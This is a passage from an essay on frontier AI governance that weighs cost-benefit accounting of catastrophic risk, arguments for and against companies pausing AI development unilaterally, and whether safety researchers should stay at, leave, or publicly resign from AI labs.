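In the version with bad financial advice, each user gains $10 and takes on an average loss of $8, which a sensible person who knew the odds might accept. In the version with the power cut, each user gains $10 because every resident of the region faces an extra 1 percent chance of losing $10,000. The total is the same in both versions, so anyone who looks only at the total has to treat the two decisions as equally good.

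Much of the objection would disappear if the winners paid the residents $400 million and the residents agreed to it. An economist might reply that the winners could do this and still be better off, but usually nobody pays, and residents don't benefit from compensation they never receive. Money also can't compensate people who have died. The total also doesn't show how evenly a loss is spread, which matters because losing $10,000 may ruin one household and barely affect another.

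The method gives strange results when the harm has no upper limit. At $9 million for each of about eight billion people, human extinction would cost $72 quadrillion. A month's delay worth $600 million would then pay for itself if it reduced the probability of extinction by one in 120 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so a company could just as easily claim that its model reduces the probability of some other catastrophe by the same amount and must therefore be released at once. For such risks, a publicly agreed fixed limit seems more useful than this kind of calculation.

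### When careful companies stop

The defence that matters most inside frontier companies is that other developers will build powerful AI whatever a careful company does. On this view, a careful company can make the outcome somewhat safer only while it remains among the leaders, so it should keep up even if that means accepting risks it dislikes. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its general promise to pause.

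In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) opposes the view he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a global pause, but wants a plan in case there isn't one. Under his plan, the careful companies would build up a lead, stop together just before AI became dangerously powerful, and use the time to make their systems safe. They would release them at the last moment before a careless rival caught up. A six-month lead would give a company six months for tests and repairs, and without a lead it would have no time for either.

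This defence holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals, they are close behind, and they would not slow down if it stopped. The company must also eventually use its lead for safety work. If it responds to every new rival by releasing sooner, it takes the risks of the race without the period of safety work that was supposed to justify them.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that every competitor can reason the same way, believing that it is the good one and must therefore lead. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares Alexander's plan with openly nationalist calls for America to win the race, and finds that they recommend almost the same behaviour. Bengio makes a similar complaint about American developers, each of which claims that only it will use the technology morally. At most one of them can be the most careful, so most of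 those making the argument are wrong about themselves.

A more practical answer is that stopping need not be permanent. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its most advanced training, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if other companies don't follow, so that the field isn't left to careless companies for long. He thinks this may be easier than an agreement to pause if others do, because that would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Something similar would work for a launch. A developer could announce four extra weeks of testing and keep the right to cut them short if a rival released a comparable model.

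The main drawback of Irving's plan is that the company falls behind while it waits to see what the others do. That loss is limited, and the company can decide in advance how much of it to accept. If a developer says it can't stop alone, it is fair to ask whether it has considered stopping for a month. Benton notes that companies that would like to stop together have a different problem, because an agreement between competitors to hold back could break antitrust law.

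### What employees owe

In an essay of October 8, 2026, Bengio appealed directly to researchers at the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of shipping the next model, so people who truly put safety first should leave. He did not condemn those who stay, and granted that they have far more information and resources than anyone outside.

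Bengio also had somewhere for them to go: LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. This makes the offer more practical but also gives him an interest in recruiting. Critics mentioned in the introduction to a podcast interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, think his approach may arrive too late to matter. If they are right, people who left to join him would give up their influence over today's models for very little benefit.

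In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) gives the most common reply to the view that people should refuse or quit these jobs. Halberstadt argues that talented engineers are queueing for the jobs, so anyone who leaves will be replaced by someone just as capable who won't care about extinction. Halberstadt adds that insiders can influence decisions, and that resigning at the right moment, especially with colleagues, has more effect than never having joined. Alexander also rejects the idea that all employees should quit, regardless of their role or how their company compares with its rivals.

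Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks that resigning publicly clearly works, and Coxon's case supports him. Antonin counts more than 115 million views of the resignation post and notes that lawmakers called for regulation. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at Anthropic also endorsed the warning in public, which made it much harder to dismiss.

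The strength of Halberstadt's argument depends on the job. It is fairly strong for a tester, because a less concerned replacement might stop looking for problems sooner. It is weak for someone whose work makes training faster, because caring about safety does little to change the result. The argument also requires employees who rely on it to be willing to object, refuse or resign. Otherwise they do the same work as their replacements would, and staying achieves nothing. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon described many former colleagues as resigned to the race and concentrating on their own work. That attitude is understandable, but it removes most of the reason for preferring them to their replacements.

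Whether or not testers should quit, they owe the people who rely on their work an accurate account of the results, including what they had no time to check. They should refuse to sign a report that hides a failed or missing test, because signing it would be dishonest even if a replacement might do so.

Halberstadt advises people who join to publish their red lines beforehand, such as the release of a model that has failed a required test. Such a line is easier to draw before one has colleagues to disappoint and shares to lose. Coxon left two months before his shares vested and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher company valuation. After the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), readers discussed whether safety staff should refuse shares altogether. One commenter thought refusing them would make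 some people easier to trust, but added that a warning can be more credible from someone who stands to lose money by giving it.
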